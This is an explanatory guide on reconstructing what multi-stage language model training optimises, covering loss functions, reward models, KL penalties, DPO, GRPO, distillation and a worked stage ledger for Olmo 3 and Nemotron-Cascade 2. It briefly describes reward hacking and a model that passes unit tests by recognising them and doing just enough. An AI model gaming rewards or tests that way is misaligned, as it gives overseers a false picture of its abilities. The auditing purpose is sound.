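# Reconstructing the composite objective of multi-stage language model training

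## What each training stage optimises, and what the reviewer has to find

A large language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to lower a loss, which measures how badly the model does at some task. The task changes from stage to stage. The model first learns to continue text of every kind, then to copy good answers, and after that to produce answers that people or programs score highly.

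Developers who publish anything about training tend to publish the losses for each stage. They seldom describe the composite objective, which is what the whole sequence of stages pushes the model towards, given its losses, data proportions, order and stopping points. A reviewer, such as an auditor, a regulator or a customer's risk officer, has to reconstruct this objective to judge whether the training suits the model's purpose.

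A few developers let outsiders inspect the whole training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the training data and every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and added 50 or 100 billion tokens to get them used to long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning followed. The whole run took about 56 days for the larger model, including about nine days for the stages after the base model. Other developers vary the process, and some add distillation from a stronger or more specialised model, but most 2026 models go through the stages in roughly this order.

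### Pretraining and midtraining

In pretraining the developer takes a corpus $D$ and trains the model, with weights $\theta$, to predict each token $s_t$ from the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the corpus. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the tokens that came next in the corpus, and it is lowest when the model reproduces the corpus frequencies. The formula does not favour true sentences over false ones, or civil sentences over abusive ones.

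The formula for the loss represents the data only by the letter $D$, so it doesn't show many of the choices about data that affect what the model learns. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, 90 times with one ending and ten times with another. The loss is lowest when the model gives the endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the ten all come from one source, and the developer samples that source nine times as often, the best probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5, but the formula stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues made choices of this kind on a large scale. They drew a mix of about six trillion tokens from a pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens, and repeated material that they judged to be of higher quality.

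Midtraining uses the same loss on a smaller, selected data mix. For Olmo 3, the mix concentrated on code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for the later stages, so even the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, was trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. For the larger model, they ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results. Merging changes the weights but has no loss of its own.

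### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$. The formula is nearly the same as before, except that only the tokens of the answer count:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The model is trained to imitate the example answers, so it learns their tone, length, layout and mistakes along with their facts. The loss on any one example depends only on the probability the model assigns to the example answer, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a harmless paraphrase or a dangerous falsehood.

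*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual reasons why developers do not stop at training on demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive to write, a fixed set does not adapt when users' preferences change, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to demonstrate. People also find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

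### Training a reward model

Comparisons are the raw material of preference optimisation. In its original form this begins with a second network, the reward model, which gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer. Developers usually make it from a pretrained language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimises

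$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt does not change it. A reviewer therefore cannot interpret a score of 7.2 without the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.

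This loss trains the grader, not the language model, so it affects the model later and indirectly. It is also hard to tell from the data what the grader learns to reward. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was correct as of its last update, and recommends checking a current source. The second answer was more up to date, longer, more hedged and more deferential to outside sources, but the label records only that the rater preferred it.

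The formula also treats all raters as having the same preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in raters' values or expertise biases the learned reward. The choice of raters is therefore part of the objective, although it doesn't appear in any loss function.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer lets the language model write its own answers and trains it to score well:

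$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a fixed checkpoint, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained hard to score well can learn to exploit the imperfections, which researchers call reward hacking.

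For a given reward, the ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model assigns answer A ten times the probability of answer B, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the odds of B over A by about 2.7, so A is still nearly four times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward multiplies those odds by about 22,000, making B about 2,200 times as likely as A. The objective therefore includes the reference model and the penalty for departing from it, whose strength is set by $\beta$, as well as the reward. Because earlier stages produced the reference model, the formula can link one stage to the next.

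Real training only approaches this solution. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights in steps of limited size, and the developer stops before reaching the ideal. Liu and colleagues note that how the penalty is tuned can materially change the model's final behaviour.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons and does without the separate reward model. The trick is to turn the ideal solution around. If $\pi^*$ is the best model for some reward, then that reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt the extra term cancels, which leaves a loss in the model's own probabilities:

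$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x,y_w)-d_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad d_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the difference between an answer's log probability under the model and under the reference model. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Because only this relative change matters, the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater saw.

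In theory, DPO and the two-step method produce the same model if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, but Liu and colleagues find that in practice the choice between them depends on the amount of data, how flexible the model is and how wrong the assumption is. A reviewer should record which method the developer used, and whether the comparisons involved the model's own answers or answers from another source.

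### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the method.

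The common algorithm here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage $\hat A_i$ and lowers that of the others, limiting the size of each step as PPO does. The developer may keep the KL penalty or remove it by setting its coefficient $\beta$ to zero.

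The normalisation determines how much each question counts. If the model gets one answer right out of eight, the correct one receives an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect in that round. The total upward push on correct answers is 2.6 with one success in eight and 4 with four in eight. Without the division by the standard deviation, the totals would be 0.9 and 2. The division thus gives the hard question a good deal more weight relative to the middling one, and these weights, which a table of data proportions does not show, keep shifting as the model improves.

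Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning ungraded. Some developers use process reward models, which score each step, though Yang and colleagues describe the usual reward as a single number at the end. Even in training labelled "RLVR", a program may not have done the scoring. Ettinger and colleagues included prompts from non-verifiable domains in their reinforcement learning data. For such prompts, a reviewer has to find out what produced the score. According to Yang and colleagues, it could be a reward model trained on comparisons, a fixed rule, or another language model acting as judge.

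### Distillation

In distillation the model learns from a teacher, which is another model. The simplest way is SFT on answers that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

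In on-policy distillation, the student gets a correction at each token, whereas RLVR typically gives it one number for a whole answer. But the formula contains no task or standard of quality apart from the teacher. To know what the stage optimises, the reviewer therefore has to know what the teacher does, and ultimately how the teacher was trained. If there are several teachers, the reviewer has to do this for each one and also find out how they are weighted. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) and *Distill What You Trust* (2026) both deal with on-policy distillation from more than one teacher.

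### Safety training is a purpose

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests using the losses above with different data or graders, so there is no separate safety loss. They can include example refusals in SFT or ask raters which of two answers is less harmful. Yang and colleagues cite work that trained reward models on harmlessness alongside helpfulness, and work that wrote rules for safety-critical behaviour directly into the reward. A reviewer who looks for one stage called "safety" may find it and still miss most of what matters, because relevant data can be in any stage and later training can weaken the effects of earlier training.

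### Three meanings of "objective"

The written objective consists of the losses and rewards as stated in the documents. If a developer rewards a model for code that passes unit tests, the written objective is that description of the reward, together with its formula.

The composite objective includes much more than the loss. For example, the tests might cover only common inputs, coding prompts might outnumber all others ten to one, $\beta$ might be close to zero, and the developer might have stopped training when a benchmark score levelled off. All of these affect what the training favours, and a reviewer who read only the loss would miss them.

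The trained model may also have acquired goals, meaning outcomes it tends to bring about in situations unlike its training. One model might pass the tests because it writes correct programs, and another because it recognises the tests and writes just enough to satisfy them. If both earn the same reward throughout training, the reviewer cannot tell from the recipe which one the developer has, and needs evidence from the finished model.

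The reviewer has to find the composite objective. This objective is a fact about the training, so someone with the right records can reconstruct much of it, and knowing it narrows down which acquired goals are worth testing for. It may not always exist in a strict sense. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and lowers its own loss, and nothing guarantees that the whole sequence lowers any single natural quantity. One can always invent a function that the final weights minimise, but it would be useless. A reconstruction is useful if it predicts how the model would have differed under a different training recipe.

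### An idea from bank supervision

Banks use statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses, and their validators review those models for what supervisors call conceptual soundness. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validators assess a model's design, including its assumptions, judgements and choice of data, as well as its construction and the tests made during development. They check whether the theory, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose. In a credit model, they can read the theory directly, for example that default becomes more likely as debt rises relative to income. A language model has no equation that states a theory like this, and nobody chose its weights individually. The closest equivalent is its training objective, which reflects the developer's choices about good and bad answers. The comparison is loose, and the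 guidance allows that for some models interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than a review of theory.

The idea's legal standing has changed. For fifteen years the standard reference was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change to national banks, that they planned to request information on banks' use of such systems.

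A separate document now covers part of the gap. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and lists extensions to model risk management among its sixteen components. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), published by the law firm, reports that the framework creates no new requirements and recognises that one-off validation is weak when updates or prompts can change how a system behaves. So a reviewer can take the method from SR 26-2, but cannot cite SR 26-2 as a rule that language models must meet.

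### The reviewer's steps

1. Draw up a stage ledger, a table with one row per stage and a column for each setting that affects the composite objective.
2. Combine the rows into one formula, with the rewards and penalties in it.
3. Add the influences that the documents omit, such as those of teachers, graders and the choice of checkpoint.
4. Work out what the order of stages changed, and how much of the safety training survived.
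5. Use checkpoints and the model's behaviour to estimate what the records do not settle.
6. Test the reconstruction against the model, then write the finding with its remaining gaps.

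## Listing every stage, loss, data source and setting

The reviewer should start a new row in the stage ledger whenever the loss, the data source or the starting checkpoint changes, even if the developer uses the same name for the training before and after the change. Each cell records a value, the page where the reviewer found it, and whether the developer stated it or the reviewer inferred it. If two passages give different values, the reviewer records both in the cell.

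NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, from March 2026, is a good model to practise on. The paper *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its training at length, and NVIDIA released the finished weights along with data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Parts of its recipe are in two earlier NVIDIA reports. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) covers the base model and much of the reused data, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) covers the previous model in the series.

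### Why each column is there

The starting checkpoint comes first because the same loss and data can produce different models from different starting weights. The name of the previous stage isn't enough to identify the checkpoint, because developers save many during a stage and the next stage may start from the one with the best test scores instead of the last one.

The loss column gives the formula, including how it averages, because developers use the name GRPO for versions that average differently. Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA use GRPO and average over all the tokens in a group of answers, so an answer of 10,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one of 1,000 tokens. Averaging within each answer first, then across answers, would give the two equal weight.

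Each data source should be listed with its mixture weight and the unit used. Developers count examples, tokens, prompts or tasks, and the choice of unit can make a large source look small. Nemotron-Cascade 2's fine-tuning data includes 160,000 long-document examples, which are under 1 per cent of the total but average 128,000 tokens each, or about 20 billion tokens altogether.

A separate column records who or what wrote the data. When NVIDIA audited the synthetic data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it found that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed examples that contained phrases such as "our values". A phrase search misses the same slant when it is worded differently, so the teacher's identity still matters after filtering.

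For the reward column, the reviewer needs the rule itself, because the name of a skill can be misleading. In NVIDIA's "structured output" tasks, the model summarises a document in JSON, a text format for structured data, following a set layout. The reward is positive if the output matches the layout exactly and zero otherwise, so a nonsensical summary with the right fields gets the same reward as an accurate one.

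NVIDIA met a similar problem in its instruction-following stage, "IF-RL". A program that only checks whether a summary stays under 300 words gives full marks to a short but badly written one. In early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade*, this kind of reward lowered the model's scores on a benchmark of human preferences. For the version of that model that always reasons before answering, NVIDIA added a reward-model score for answers that passed the check. Nemotron-Cascade 2 also went through "IF-RL", but NVIDIA left out the reward-model score and relied on later stages to reverse the drop in preference scores.

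If the grader is a trained model, it needs its own row. NVIDIA made the RLHF grader for Nemotron 3 Nano from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The grader reads two answers, reasons about them, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and gives the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for each point of distance between its scores and the reference scores, and by a further 10 for breaking the format. The reference scores came from two collections of preference data and a synthetic safety set, so the reviewer has to trace those too.

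The reference model and β each get their own column, because a reviewer can't interpret β without knowing which model the penalty keeps the trained model close to. If β is zero, the loss doesn't include the reference model, and the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on how far the model moves from its starting point.

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, so it can change how much a data source counts. NVIDIA pretrained the base model on 25 trillion tokens and switched to mostly high-quality data at the 94 per cent mark. The learning rate had been falling since the 80 per cent mark, so the weights were changing more slowly throughout training on this data.

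To compare step counts, a reviewer needs to know what each step contains. One step of supervised fine-tuning for Nemotron-Cascade 2 covers 64 sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, while one step of most of its reinforcement learning covers 2,048 answers. The number of steps can greatly affect results even when nothing else changes. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of the Allen Institute's model, Ettinger and colleagues resumed the larger model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days, with more passes over the same data. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. This is one run of one model, but the two versions would look identical in a ledger that didn't record the number of steps.

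Prompt filters determine which prompts the loss is averaged over. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from RLHF because it trusted its reward model less than an answer-checking program on those prompts. Including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition benchmark, by 2 per cent. Some filters run during training, such as the one Yang and colleagues use in their instruction-following stage, which drops any prompt whose answers all pass or all fail.

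The last column gives the rule for choosing the final checkpoint. If a developer saves twenty checkpoints and keeps the one with the best benchmark average, the benchmark has influenced the result without appearing in any loss. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage after the base model several times with different learning rates and other settings, so they made this kind of choice at the end of each of these stages.

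### The ledger for Nemotron-Cascade 2

The first rows come from *Nemotron 3 Nano*, because Yang and colleagues start from its base model. They cover two phases of pretraining on 25 trillion tokens in total, and training on another 121 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents. In the long-document training, 79 per cent of the data came from the second pretraining phase, 20 per cent was question answering over documents, and 1 per cent was synthetic retrieval. The pretraining data already included synthetic general, scientific and coding tasks in the style of fine-tuning examples.

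The rows below cover the stages after the base model. Each stage starts from the model produced by the stage above it, though Yang and colleagues do not specify which checkpoint they used.

| Stage | Data | Reward or grader | KL coefficient (β) | Peak learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 27 million examples | None; imitation of example answers | None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 |
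| Instruction-following RL | Prompts with checkable instructions | Program; zero for unfinished answers | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 180 |
| Multi-domain RL | 55% multiple choice, 30% tool calling, 15% structured output | Correct option; correct database state; correct layout | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 70 |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts from the RL stages, plus mathematics | Three teacher checkpoints | Not stated | 2 × 10⁻⁶ or 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 40–50 or 52 |
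| RLHF | Two human-preference sets and a synthetic safety set | Qwen3-based grader, plus length terms | 0.03 (but see below) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 or 25 |
| Long-context RL | Questions that draw on several documents | Another Qwen3 model as judge | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 |
| Code RL | 3,500 hard programming problems | Test cases; pass or fail | Not stated for this stage | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 |
| Software RL, code repair | Repair tasks, mostly without a runnable environment | GPT-OSS-120B as grader | Not stated for this stage | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 40–50 |
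| Software RL, agentic | Issues in runnable code repositories | Compilation and unit tests | Not stated for this stage | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated |

The figure of 27 million is the sum of the counts that Yang and colleagues give for each subject. About 40 per cent of the examples are general chat, and about half are mathematics, code and science. Only 4,000, or roughly 0.015 per cent, are safety examples. These are counts of available examples, and the mixture weights NVIDIA used to sample them are missing. The weights matter because NVIDIA does not always sample in proportion to dataset size. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it went through small datasets many times and large ones only a few times.

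The same counts show that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated more than half of the fine-tuning examples, including the code and science answers and most of the chat. Yang and colleagues also used it to filter problems for code RL, discarding every problem it solved in all of eight attempts, and as the grader in the code-repair stage. The ledger lists the model in three rows, making it clear that one outside model affects three stages, which a reader could easily miss when going through the report section by section.

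Multi-domain RL is unusual in having exact percentages, but these don't show how much repetition varies between domains. Seventy steps of 128 prompts make 8,960 prompts. The tool-calling share would be about 2,700, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists only 690 tasks in that environment, a simulated office with five databases and 26 tools. If Yang and colleagues used the whole set, each task appeared about four times in training. By the same calculation, training covered fewer than one in 25 of the 135,000 multiple-choice questions.

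Distillation needs extra rows for its teachers. The mathematics teacher is the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning, and a second teacher comes from the two RL stages that followed. The third comes from a separate RLHF run that started from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so it is outside the main sequence of stages. Yang and colleagues compare distillation with RLHF runs of 100 and 160 steps, but they do not say whether the third teacher came from one of those runs. They also do not report what share of prompts went to each teacher.

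Software-engineering RL needs two rows because its two parts use different graders. In the first, code repair, most tasks had no environment to run the code in, so GPT-OSS-120B judged the repairs. Training ignored any prompt for which no answer scored above 0.5. In the second, the model worked as an agent inside a repository, with up to 200 turns to inspect files, edit code and run tests, and the reward came from compilation and the tests. Yang and colleagues removed issues that an intermediate model always solved and discarded 90 per cent of those it never solved. The number of steps is missing here, so the learning rate cannot be fully reconstructed either, because the appendix gives it a minimum of zero and its value at any point depends on the length of the run.

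The column for the final checkpoint has the fewest entries. Yang and colleagues chose the distillation teachers by their validation scores in each benchmark category. They stopped long-context RL at about 30 steps because answer length grew rapidly after that. They give no rule for choosing the released model.

### Settings that conflict

Yang and colleagues write in their general description of the RL set-up that they "remove KL divergence term entirely" throughout. But in the RLHF section, they set its coefficient to 0.03 to preserve the model's abilities in other domains. The hyperparameter tables in the appendix, which could have resolved the discrepancy, don't list the coefficient.

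*Nemotron-Cascade* probably explains the inconsistency. It has the same paragraph almost word for word, and the paragraph is consistent there because NVIDIA set the coefficient to zero in RLHF too. The paragraph was probably carried over, and 0.03 is probably right, since it comes with a reason. The ledger should label this explanation as an inference.

The two values describe different objectives, since the reference model has an effect only if the coefficient is 0.03. Yang and colleagues do not name the reference model either, though the checkpoint from the end of distillation is the obvious candidate. Over 30 steps the practical difference may be small. The general statement is the only evidence that β was zero in code RL and software RL, so the conflict makes those cells less certain too.

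Another conflict concerns overlong filtering, which excludes from training any answer that reaches the length limit. Without the filter, these unfinished answers usually get low scores, which pushes the model to write less. NVIDIA noted this effect when it left the filter off in *Nemotron-Cascade*. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists the filter as off in its main text but on in its appendix, for both RLHF and long-context RL, so the reviewer can't tell whether those stages penalized the model for reaching the length limit.

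The remaining conflicts matter less. Distillation has two reported learning rates, and RLHF has two reported step counts. Yang and colleagues count 372,000 chat examples without reasoning, but the two sources they list for these examples total 630,000. A reviewer should record these conflicts and return to them only if a later calculation depends on them.

### A reward defined in another report

The largest gap in the RLHF row is the missing formulas for the length adjustment and conciseness bonus. Yang and colleagues write only that they apply the same ones as Nemotron 3 Nano, so the gap is easy to mistake for an ordinary citation. Both terms are part of the reward, so the reviewer has to look up their formulas.

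NVIDIA introduced them because answers grew quickly during RLHF. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the grader never sees. *Nemotron 3 Nano* defines the adjustment within each group of 16 answers to a prompt. If an answer's reasoning has length $\ell_i$, its score for brevity is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

so the shortest reasoning in the group gets 1 and the longest gets 0. Subtracting the group's average from each score gives $\tilde w_i$. NVIDIA does the same for the length of the final answer and adds both to the grader's score:

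$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Two conciseness bonuses are added to the base score. The response with the shortest reasoning gets 0.5 if its base score reaches the 80th percentile of the group, and the one with the shortest final answer gets 0.5 on the same condition. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses β for these bonuses, which are unrelated to the KL penalty, so a reviewer who searches the report for β to find the KL coefficient could copy the wrong number into the ledger.

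These terms are large for a scale that runs from 1 to 5. Suppose the grader gives 4.5 to the response that is longest in both parts and 4.0 to the one that is shortest in both. The adjustment alone shifts the gap by one point in favor of the shorter response, which finishes half a point ahead. If the shorter response also qualifies for both bonuses, the total shift due to length is two points, half the range of the helpfulness scale.

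The formula measures length relative to the shortest and longest responses in the group, so the full adjustment applies whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. When the grader gives all 16 responses the same score, the differences in reward depend only on length. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30 per cent during the training of Nemotron 3 Nano without a loss of accuracy, so the terms seem to have worked as intended. But someone who read only the Nemotron-Cascade 2 report would describe the stage as training on human preferences, and would not know how much of the reward was for brevity.

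Even after following the citation, the reviewer has to assume some of the settings. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt, then averaged the scores from the two matches. Yang and colleagues compared every pair, which takes 120. They report aggregating the scores in the same way, so presumably they averaged over all 15 opponents. They do not restate the 0.5 coefficients, and "same" could mean the method alone or the method with its settings.

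*Nemotron-Cascade* describes another term of this kind. In RLHF, if the prompt was in English and the response contained tokens from another language, NVIDIA replaced the response's reward with the lowest score in the batch minus 10. Yang and colleagues do not mention this penalty for the newer model, so a reviewer should ask whether they dropped it or kept it without reporting it.

### What three levels of disclosure leave blank

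Olmo 3 comes closest to a complete record of how a model was trained. Besides the checkpoints and data, Ettinger and colleagues released the training logs and the code for training, data processing and evaluation. They published the mixes used in training and the larger pools they drew from, which include about two trillion tokens for midtraining and 640 billion for long documents. A reviewer can therefore see which data they left out as well as what they used. They released separate datasets for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. A tool called OlmoTrace also links passages in the model's answers to matching training text.

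Some cells stay hard to fill even then. The team merged checkpoints and used evaluations to decide which to keep, and released files don't fully explain those decisions. If an outside model wrote some of the synthetic reasoning, Olmo's release doesn't cover that model's training. The reviewer should ask for the scores of the rejected runs and the reasons for rejecting them.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 is more open than many open-weight models, whose developers release little beyond the final weights. Most cells in the table have a value, and a reviewer can check some of them using the released data. But NVIDIA lists only one post-trained model and no intermediate checkpoints among the released items, so nobody outside the company can examine the three teachers or measure what any one stage changed.

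Developers write system cards for closed models mainly to report how a finished model did in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with a summary of its evaluations in areas such as biological weapons, cyber skills and resistance to malicious instructions. A reviewer can learn from these results how the model behaves, but can't use them to fill in any column of the ledger.

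The cards' training sections also seem to change little from one model to the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences between its training section and earlier ones. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and clearer communication. If thezvi is right, a reviewer cannot use the training section to work out which stage produced these improvements.

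Anthropic's documents contain clues about what to request. The company tested a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. Comparing that variant's ledger with the released model's would show which rows Anthropic counts as safety training. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one ledger should cover both. If they respond differently, a reviewer should look at the safeguards first.

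For a closed model, a reviewer should leave each cell empty until the developer supplies a value. A phrase such as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" identifies the method but not the data, grader, β or number of steps.

| Ledger columns | Olmo 3 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | What to request from a closed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Released for each stage | Final model released; intermediate ones not listed | A family tree of checkpoints, with side branches |
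| Loss, reward and grader | Training code released | Spread over three reports | Reward code, grader instructions and the weight of each term |
| Data, weights and authorship | Exact mixes and source pools | Data released; most sampling weights missing | Tokens or prompts drawn from each source, and who wrote them |
| Reference model, β, learning rate, steps | Code and training logs | Mostly stated, with conflicts and gaps | The configuration file for each run |
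| Prompt filters | Data-processing code and final datasets | Described in prose | The rules, and a sample of rejected prompts |
| Rule for the final checkpoint | Evaluation code; decisions partly explained | Given for the teachers, missing for the final model | Scores of all candidates, and the reason for the choice |

If a developer will grant only one request, the most useful one is for the configuration files. The training program reads its settings from them, so they are a more reliable record than a description written months later. For example, one line would show whether β was 0 or 0.03. The reward code is the next most useful, since a summary can easily leave out length terms and language penalties. A developer that considers these files too sensitive to share may still let a reviewer read them on its premises.

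When the answer is no, the reviewer should use the range of possible values in later steps instead of picking the most plausible one. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, that means working out the RLHF stage once with each of the two values of β.

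## How the stages combine into one formula

Once the ledger is full, the reviewer needs to work out the combined effect of its rows. For stages that maximise a reward and penalise departure from a reference model, there is an exact formula, at least in theory. Each stage multiplies the model's probabilities by a known factor, and the factors from successive stages multiply together. Supervised fine-tuning works differently, and several common features of real training make the formula less reliable.

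### The best model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the aim is to find the distribution $\pi$ over answers that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign makes this a minimisation, and the reward can then go inside the logarithm:

$$\min_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

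The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to one. Call their sum $Z$, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model is therefore the one given earlier, the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

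Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The formula is older than language models. Dymetman (2026) traces it through control theory and statistical physics in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A stage gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. The factor for B is $e^2$, or about 7.39, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. This distribution has an average reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a net of 0.41, which is the highest possible. Leaving the model unchanged would give an average reward of 0.20 with no penalty. Always answering B would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of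 0.80, for a net of 0.20.

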